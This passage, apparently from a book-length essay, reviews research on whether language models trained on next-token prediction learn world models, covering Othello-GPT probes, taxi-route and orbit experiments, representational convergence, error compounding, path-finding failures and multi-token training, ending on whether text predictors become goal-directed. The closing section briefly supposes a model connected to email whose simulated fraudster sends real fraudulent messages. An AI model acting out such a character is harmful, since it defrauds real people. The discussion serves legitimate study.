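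Richens, Abel and colleagues use a similar comparison to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. If the harbour stays the same, an agent can plan for any goal using the transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each combination of wind and vane at the next step. These probabilities contain some causal knowledge, since they give the results of the agent's own actions. But almost any such probabilities are compatible with either the wind moving the vane or the vane moving the wind, so they don't determine what causes what among things that change at the same time.

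### What it means for a policy to contain a model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They are replying partly to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations. Their theorem rules out an agent that is competent at many long goals but whose policy contains no information about what its actions do. In an environment too complicated for anyone to learn an accurate model, no training method could guarantee such competence.

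However, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a simulator inside it. A robot carrying a printed table of when to beep once and when to beep twice would answer the queries about the door correctly without simulating anything. The table would still contain the number at which the robot changes its answer, and hence an estimate of how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

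A table that covered every composite goal would be impossibly large. A network with limited capacity would have to compress it, and could do so efficiently by storing the transition probabilities and calculating from them. That makes an internal model plausible in a very general agent. But this argument relies on limited memory, as Wentworth's does, and isn't part of the theorem. To learn how an agent represents its environment, researchers still have to examine its internal activity.

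The theorem also doesn't show that a system with a good world model has goals. A program could store every transition probability exactly and still always take the first action on its list. It would predict perfectly but fail at most goals. The algorithm would fail to recover the program's stored probabilities, because it infers them only from competent choices.

So if intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals, we have strong reason to think it requires predictive knowledge. But low log loss alone doesn't show that a language model has a world model in this sense, because the theorem assumes competence at multi-step goals. We would have to establish that competence first, or look for the world model directly.

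## What language models learn about the world from text

A transcript of a board game lists the moves but doesn't show the board. If a model is trained only on transcripts, researchers can check whether it has learned to track where the pieces are, because they know the correct positions after each move.

### A board inside a network trained on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares and did not include the rules or the fact that the squares form a grid.

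After training, the model's top-rated move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation couldn't explain this, because a second copy, trained without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unfamiliar games.

They then trained probes, classifiers like those that detected chess concepts in Maia-2's internal activity. The best probe misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

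A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used its representation of the board to predict moves.

Simple linear probes had failed to read the Othello board from the network's activations, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours" with every turn, so a linear probe for "black" has no fixed pattern to find. Linear probes worked when the labels were "mine" and "yours", and researchers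 could change the network's representation of the board by adding and subtracting vectors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

It is less clear whether the network computes the board by a single method. The 2023 analysis found hints of several circuits for predicting legal moves late in the game. Other researchers concluded in 2024 that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many rules for particular situations instead of one general procedure. These rules could be accurate on ordinary games but fail on unusual ones.

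### Two rides to the same corner

Choosing legal moves in a game is, by itself, weak evidence that a language model has a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

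They proposed a stricter test, in which a model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. They applied it to models trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each ride was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks, which wander before they reach the destination.

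The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when two rides had reached the same corner with the same destination, it often allowed different continuations for each. On a test of this consistency, where the true map scores 1, it scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors didn't seem to explain the impossible streets.

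Detours showed why this might matter. At each step, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's choice with another legal turn:

| Chance of a random detour at each step | Valid routes, trained on shortest paths | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A ride with a detour usually isn't the shortest route from its start, so the shortest-route model's training data contained few examples like it, while random walks include many inefficient turns.

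### The map that the routes concealed

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk model and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the model's internal activity whether the taxi was there. For 89% of the streets they tested, they could also identify the intersection a legal move would lead to.

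They confirmed that the model used this map by "teleporting" the taxi. They subtracted the pattern for its current intersection and added the pattern for one next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they used the pattern for a random intersection and 0% without the edit.

Most of the errors occurred because the model lost track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may suggest a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened most often when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data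 but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange street map.

Beckmann and colleagues reduced the errors by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of rides with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a difficult detour test rose from 63% to 72%, though many detours still failed.

The shortest-route model did much worse on the same internal measures, with only 13% of its intersections reaching the 90% standard. This result depends partly on the measure, since Vafa and colleagues' own probe had identified the current intersection in 91% of cases. The 2024 conclusion seems roughly right about the shortest-route model but wrong about the model trained on random walks, which had a faithful map but sometimes failed to locate the current position on it.

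The training objective also mattered. In smaller models trained on random walks, a probe recovered 82% of streets after next-token training alone and 95% when training also required the models to predict their own next internal state.

### What it means to recover a law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, with the planets' coordinates turned into tokens. Its predictions of new orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions explain all the variation.

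To test for a deeper model, they developed an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. The probe works in four steps, which are easiest to follow with Othello:

1. The researchers specify the state that ought to matter, which in Othello is the board.
2. They make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For example, they give each board a random label of 0 or 1, so all sequences of moves that lead to the same board have the same label.
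3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They compare the copies' answers on new sequences. Two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer from each copy, while sequences that lead to different boards should often get different answers.

For orbits, the state consisted of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

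The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state. By this standard, a model has recovered a law only if it applies the law consistently to a new task that depends on it.

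On Othello, next-token training didn't improve the transformer's scores on the probe, but it helped a lot on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time and one without pretraining 75%. The probe may be too strict here, because it gives similar boards unrelated labels, whereas similar boards usually have similar answers in real tasks.

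When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Such a model preserves the information required for its next prediction, much as a value-equivalent model preserves the information relevant to a robot's reward. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model. It helped there, because mistaking one intersection for another did little harm if the same turns were legal at both.

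### Kepler without Newton

Part of the orbit model's failure came from how it received coordinates. The researchers had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, and each bin's internal representation was random at the start of training. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that it had learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

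Researchers trained new models on continuous coordinates of a planet's orbit and added noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. With the last 100 positions as input, a model's internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only the last two positions as input, the model encoded the force better than the ellipse, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which needs only the planet's current place and motion, but the model could no longer fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit.

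The model with the longer input predicted orbits better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. This counts against the claim that better prediction leads to deeper understanding. The ellipses were accurate, since planets in the simulation followed them, but a model that has learned only ellipses can't predict what would happen if a passing star pulled a planet off course. The training data contained no such events, so learning about them would not have lowered the loss.

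Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the 2025 test damaged what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the pretrained network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from it. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 0.45 for a probe that used only the raw coordinates. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and training on them weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

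Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. In a simulation of a supernova, the original networks predicted poorly and the linear probe recovered almost nothing, but the correlation rose to 0.71 after fine-tuning, apparently because the network learned the answer during fine-tuning.

This is a strong objection to treating fine-tuning as a neutral measurement. However, a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting model reached an R² of about 0.9 on its own data, which were easier. A network can therefore contain a lot of information about force without using it to calculate orbits. If ordinary fine-tuning destroys that information, the model is less useful for new tasks.

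### From small models to large ones

These networks are tiny by current standards, and each learned a single subject. A frontier system has been trained on physics textbooks and street maps, and it can write a program that applies Newton's law instead of estimating each force. Training on varied text should also favour deeper world models, just as having many goals favours accurate perception. For example, ellipses are enough to predict a list of planetary positions, but not a page about tides or rockets.

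Tests on larger models have found similar inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

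In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of an orbiting planet and the force at 10 of them, though the prompt didn't identify these numbers as forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

*What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (2026) tested whether models could work out unpublished mathematical rules from examples of problems governed by them. The stronger model succeeded on one family of problems, came close on another and failed on a third. It did better on a published theory, but in two of four preliminary answers it named the theory's author before seeing any problems. Large models can therefore find some structure that isn't already in their training text, though not reliably.

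The advantage of the small experiments is that researchers know the true state at every step. They show that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning a general law, and that a model with an accurate map can still produce bad outputs. Neither result depends on the model being small, but broader training could make both situations less common. The experiments don't show how often a frontier system's model of something is incomplete.

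### Whether different models converge

Researchers also study large models by comparing them with each other. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from text and another from images. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. If the hypothesis is right, a good text model may represent much of what a vision model represents.

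The original study used 1,024 images with captions. For each caption, the researchers found the *k* other captions with the most similar representations in a language model. For the matching image, they found the *k* other images with the most similar representations in a vision model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If *k* is 10 and three neighbours match, an item scores 0.3. Two random lists of 10 would share about 1% of their neighbours on average.

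This score rose as models became more capable, but it may not require much agreement. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog on a beach might just be other dogs. A set of millions would include many dogs on beaches, so the models would have to agree about finer details. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that agreement collapses on larger datasets unless *k* grows in proportion. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions produced fine-grained agreement.

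A second problem is that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the upward trend disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of representations, but the trend remained for measures based on neighbours. So better models increasingly match in which things they represent as most alike, but not in how far apart they place them.

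*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even real similarity between representations doesn't establish what they are about, and calls for tests of how models use them in tasks. The remaining convergence is still some evidence that text carries information about the visible world. It falls far short of showing that all good models approach one complete picture of reality, and it doesn't show whether either model can predict the effects of an action.

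### Language models as simulators

Simulation tests measure how well a model predicts the results of actions. If an AI agent types a command to delete a file, the simulator has to predict what the computer will display, and its later predictions must reflect that the file is gone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls a model that does this a language world model and covers seven domains, including web search, command-line terminals and Android phones. Developers want such simulators because agents could practise in them without access to the real systems.

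Without special training, language models have not reliably predicted how an environment will change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 test on text games in which strong models had only modest success at predicting the exact next state when something significant changed. They struggled with arithmetic and with changes that the environment made by itself. Fine-tuning on records of states and actions helped a great deal. Smaller open models then made nearly perfect predictions in structured games about household tasks and science experiments, but did much worse in a simulated online shop. This may be partly because a search query doesn't reveal what the shop has in stock.

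*From Word to World* (2025) found strong evidence that language models can learn to simulate text environments, but the benefits depended on the environment's complexity and how well the training data covered agents' behavior. An agent that tries something new may put the simulator in a situation its training data didn't cover, as a detour did with the taxi model.

A simulator can be useful without being accurate in every detail. According to *GlobeBench* (2026), earlier studies improved agents by using language models as simulators. But a simulator with a high success rate can still have a serious flaw. If it gets every message right except that deleted files sometimes reappear, an agent trained in it might learn to be careless about deleting files. *GlobeBench* therefore contains 1,632 recorded interactions, each testing one skill, and compares the model's prediction with the actual result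 of the action.

### Forecasts of events after the training data

Events after a model's training data ends are a fairer test of its understanding of politics or sport than earlier events, whose outcomes it may have read about. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts with the outcomes of questions on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

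Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.196 on events before its training cutoff and 0.186 on 1,502 markets after it. For every Claude model tested, the two scores were within 0.03 of each other. If the models had only been recalling outcomes, their scores should have been much worse after the cutoff. Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0.030 better on the later events than a forecast based only on how often such questions turn out "yes". This advantage is modest, and pretraining may not account for all of it.

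Memory still mattered for famous events. Before the cutoff, the models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on obscure ones, but after it they did worse on the heavily traded ones. The average correlation between the models' errors also rose from 0.42 to 0.62. The models may share gaps in their knowledge, or some of the events may have surprised everyone.

We can't use scores to tell these explanations apart unless we know the best score any forecaster could get. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trains language models to forecast world events with reinforcement learning, notes that nobody knows this limit for social events. If the best possible Brier score on these markets were 0.18, Sonnet 4.5 would be close to the limit, but if it were 0.10, the model would be missing a great deal that it could have worked out.

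## Where next-token training fails

The taxi model had an accurate street map but still lost track of its position on long rides, while the orbit model predicted well without learning to use Newton's law. Critics of next-token prediction often conflate these two problems. A model may have learned good probabilities and still go wrong when it generates a long text from its own output, or training may have failed to teach it good probabilities at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the two problems need different remedies. Software that checks the output and backs up after a mistake can help a model that has learned mostly good probabilities, but it can't supply a plan that the model never learned.

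### Do errors compound?

LeCun made the best-known argument about generation in a 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and nothing written later can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

| Length of answer | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% |
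|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but says it can't get rid of the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he also said such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. A model that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.1% has an even chance of completing 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the reachable task ten times longer, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps.

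Both readings depend on errors being independent and irreversible. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions describe systems in use. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of LeCun's argument, which holds only if extending an answer never brings it closer to the correct one. That condition fits a telephone number, where a wrong digit stays wrong, but not a calculation in which a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, checks the result and changes it to 408.

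Even a modest ability to recover from mistakes can keep a model on the right track most of the time. Suppose that at each step, a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of correcting its mistake. In the long run, it will be on the right track for 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, of its steps.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that errors are independent, noting that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text. It also argues that if errors compounded uniformly, sampling several answers and taking the most common one wouldn't improve accuracy. This second argument is weak, because if 37% of a model's answers are right and the rest are wrong in different ways, the right answer is still the most common.

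One error can also make later errors more likely. Under teacher forcing, a model trains on true text, so it gets little practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect of this in a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a long list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

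The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each turn only on whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total. Models with over 200 billion weights handled a long error-free record almost perfectly, but they too did worse when the record contained mistakes. This is roughly what a good text predictor would do, since a record full of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums. For these models, LeCun's formula with a constant e is too optimistic.

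### A path that training doesn't teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan's example of a failure in training is a puzzle about finding a path. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, like the arms of a star, and one of them ends at the goal. The model receives the links in random order, then the start and the goal, and must write out the path. For example:

- **Links:** 4→20, 7→3, 12→5, 9→4, 7→9, 3→12
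- **Start and goal:** 7 and 20
- **Answer:** 7, 9, 4, 20

The puzzle is easy to solve backwards. Only 4 leads to 20, only 9 leads to 4, and 9 comes straight from the start.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it predicts 4, its input already contains the true path so far, 7 and 9. Only one link leaves 9, so the model can copy 4 from the list without knowing where the goal is. It can predict 20 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

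The shortcut fails only for the 9, because two links leave the start. To choose the right one, the model has to trace the path back from the goal before it writes anything. Predicting the later nodes could have taught it the separate steps of that calculation, but the shortcut already makes those predictions easy, so only the 9 is left to teach them. If the model gets a single backward step wrong, its answer is no better than a guess, so it can't learn the full method gradually, just as with factoring.

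Average log loss can hide this failure. Suppose a puzzle has two paths and 19 nodes to predict after the start. A model that gives each possible first step a probability of 0.5 and predicts everything else perfectly will get half its answers wrong, but its total loss is only 1 bit, or about 0.05 bits per node.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 puzzles and tested them on new ones of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which had already had ordinary pretraining:

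| Paths | Nodes per path, with the start | Ordinary training | Dummy tokens in place of the answer | Answer written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model did about as well as random guessing among the paths. Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way on the puzzles with up to ten paths. When the researchers chose the first step at random on those puzzles, the trained networks almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

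GPT-2 Large solved nearly all the puzzles when the answer was written from goal to start, which made every step a simple lookup. So the network could learn the necessary steps, but ordinary forward training didn't lead it to combine them.

Training with dummy tokens is a more general remedy, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training. The tokens hide the true answer from the model's input, so the model has to work out every node from the puzzle alone. This removes the shortcut but makes training harder, and the smaller networks trained from scratch failed on almost every version of the puzzle. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) says the method works inconsistently, but counts it as further evidence that teacher forcing is at fault.

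Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no checking software could extract a plan from a model that failed like this. That seems too strong for the star graph, because a program could try each path and keep the one that reaches the goal. But if a task had ten such choices in a row, with ten options each, and the program could check only the final result, it might have to try ten billion combinations.

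They suspect that fiction has the same structure. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to be a double agent. The writer has to plan the explanation before writing the betrayal, but a model trained on the finished story can predict the explanation from the betrayal, so it may never learn to plan the betrayal around the explanation. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from this problem. Pretraining data also includes reviews and plot summaries, some of which reveal the twist first, so a large model may have other ways to learn about plots.

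### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction gives a network extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same preceding text. With k outputs, the loss is the average of their log losses:

L_k(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_m log p_θ,m(x_{t+m} | x_1, …, x_t)

Here T is the length of the text and m runs from 1 to k. In the puzzle, the second output must predict the 4 from an input that stops at 7, so it can't rely on having seen the 9. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that adding one extra output raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on puzzles with two paths of five nodes, using 500,000 training examples. Ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Their models still generated one token at a time from the first output, so the improvement came from the change in training.

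Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a two-layer network and paths of only three nodes. On these paths, the second output's target is the goal itself, which trains the first layer to look for the goal. The second layer can learn to find the node that links to the goal. Ordinary training mixes the learning signals for the two layers, and the network doesn't learn this backward method.

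Removing the shortcut explains only part of the advantage of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, where the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary training learned these with enough data, but multi-token training did better in most settings. On a logic test, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula is true, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 28% with two outputs and 87% with seven. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

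Other experiments have had mixed results. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that multi-token prediction with four outputs failed on puzzles with five paths of length five, and that only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them all. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) raised the best accuracy on a block-stacking task from 77.9% to 85.7%, using two outputs and other changes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods of this type made a model noticeably worse at predicting the next token. Developers still use multi-token prediction in large models such as DeepSeek-V3.

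### Tasks with many right answers

Many useful tasks have no single answer, unlike the star graph, which has only one correct path. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first because it connects spies to shoes.

In one test task, a model must produce two siblings followed by their parent. The sensible method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. A model trained on the next token learns to predict the parent from the siblings, which is easy, and then has to learn pair by pair which children go together. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. Next-token training can still learn the task, but it needs far more data.

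Each model's score was the share of its outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. On this task and another about finding triangles in a network of links, teacherless training raised the score of a model with 2 billion weights almost fivefold. With ordinary next-token training, the model failed mostly by repeating its training examples. Smaller language models gained much less or nothing. In a more realistic test on news summaries, teacherless training made larger models' summaries only slightly more varied.

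Putting the parent first would make the sibling task easier for next-token training, much as writing the path backwards did. No reordering would make the triangle task easier, because each corner depends on the other two.

### What the lowest loss would guarantee

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result that seems to favour next-token training. It concerns tests that take some real text and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model, and output yes or no. For example, a test might output yes when a calculation contains a mistake. If it outputs yes 10 percentage points more often for the model's tokens, its advantage is 0.1. Cao and Vempala show that minimising next-token loss can produce a model against which no test of limited size and running time has an advantage above a chosen level ε.

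The proof turns a successful test into a better predictor. If a test has advantage α, one can make the model less likely to produce the continuations that give it away. This lowers the average loss per token by at least

α²/(4k)

in natural units. With α = 0.1 and k = 10, the reduction is at least 0.00025. So if a somewhat larger model can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists. Nobody has to find the test or train against it.

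The guarantee has several conditions:

- It covers recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward in a working memory, and not the transformers that most language models use.
- The model must have the lowest expected loss possible within its limits on size and running time. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training finds it, or how much data that would take.
- The required size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document, but the running time can grow exponentially with k.
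- The model continues from real text and the test sees only k tokens, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that has already written thousands of tokens of its own.

The running time matters because the improved predictor in the proof goes through every continuation of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 250,000 and k = 10, there are about 10^54 continuations. Cao and Vempala think running times this long are unavoidable for some texts, such as large numbers followed by their prime factors, which a small test can easily check.

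The star graph doesn't contradict the theorem. A simple test that checks whether a path ends at the goal would catch a model that guesses the first step, if ε is small enough for one bad choice to count. By the theorem, that model can't have the lowest possible loss, and its loss is in fact a full bit higher than a better model's. Cao and Vempala describe the best model within the limits, but Bachmann and Nagarajan show that gradual training can stop at a much worse one.

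### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers strengthen this behavior with reinforcement learning. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the running-total experiment on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at the task rather than continue the pattern, or that the models work through each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns helped models without reasoning, which fits the second explanation.

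The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Accuracy therefore doesn't have to collapse over long outputs, although this task is easier than one in which each step depends on the last, because the numbers can be added in any order. These models are now more than a year old.

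Errors still accumulate on some long tasks. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly over long sequences of simple steps, and that larger models make fewer mistakes per step but still have this problem. Dividing a task into isolated steps helped more than shortening the text the model had to read. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that reasoned one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, even in environments with no randomness. Agents that explicitly looked ahead and compared whole sequences of actions recovered much more often.

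Models can sometimes correct their own errors, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback, such as a test result, and can even make answers worse. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding by themselves.

Written reasoning can remove the star graph's difficulty. If a model first writes that 20 comes from 4, 4 from 9 and 9 from 7, every token is a simple lookup, including the first node of the final answer. But the model has to learn to write those steps, from examples or from reward. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that such examples are hard to provide for less structured work like fiction.

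Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that reasoning would easily solve their open-ended tasks. Developers design reasoning methods to improve a single answer, not to produce many answers that differ from each other and from the training data. A model could list candidates and reject the bad ones, but that becomes hopeless when there are too many to list and the model hasn't learned which are worth trying.

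## Whether a text predictor becomes goal-directed

Evidence that a language model represents goals is not by itself evidence that it pursues any. People write to persuade, to sell things and to get out of trouble, and these goals affect their next words, so information about the goals helps a model predict the words. Similarly, a novelist working out how a murderer would hide a body has to understand the murderer's goal but doesn't have to share it.

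Pursuing a goal and predicting text lead to different results when the most likely continuation doesn't achieve the goal. Suppose the villain of a story has a nearly perfect plan to rob a bank. A system that pursued the villain's goal would make the robbery succeed, but a predictor will probably have him make a careless mistake, because that is how such stories usually go.

### Simulators and the characters they produce

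The best-known account of this difference is *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture by a researcher who writes under the name janus. The essay compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern how a person and a rock move, but the person's goals aren't goals of the laws. Similarly, a model supplies a rule for how text continues, and a program that applies the rule repeatedly can produce characters who plan and argue. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. Two simulacra in one story can have opposite goals, and both may disappear when the scene changes.

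The essay's main claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own ability. A better predictor doesn't have to simulate more skilled agents, since it can also predict unskilled ones. Lower log loss therefore doesn't automatically make the model, or the characters it simulates, better at achieving goals.

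The essay describes text generation as a simulation whose state is the text itself, whatever calculations the network uses to continue it. This is a weaker claim than the one some readers took from the word "simulator", that the network steps a miniature Earth forward in time to find the next word.

Simulated goals can still have real effects. If someone connects a model to an email account, a simulated fraudster sends real emails. But if janus is right, the fraud should last only as long as the text calls for a fraudster, whereas a system with its own goal would keep that goal across prompts.

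### Goals as facts about the writer

A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces text, but a language model is trained only on the text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that models sometimes infer parts of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences affect what the models write.

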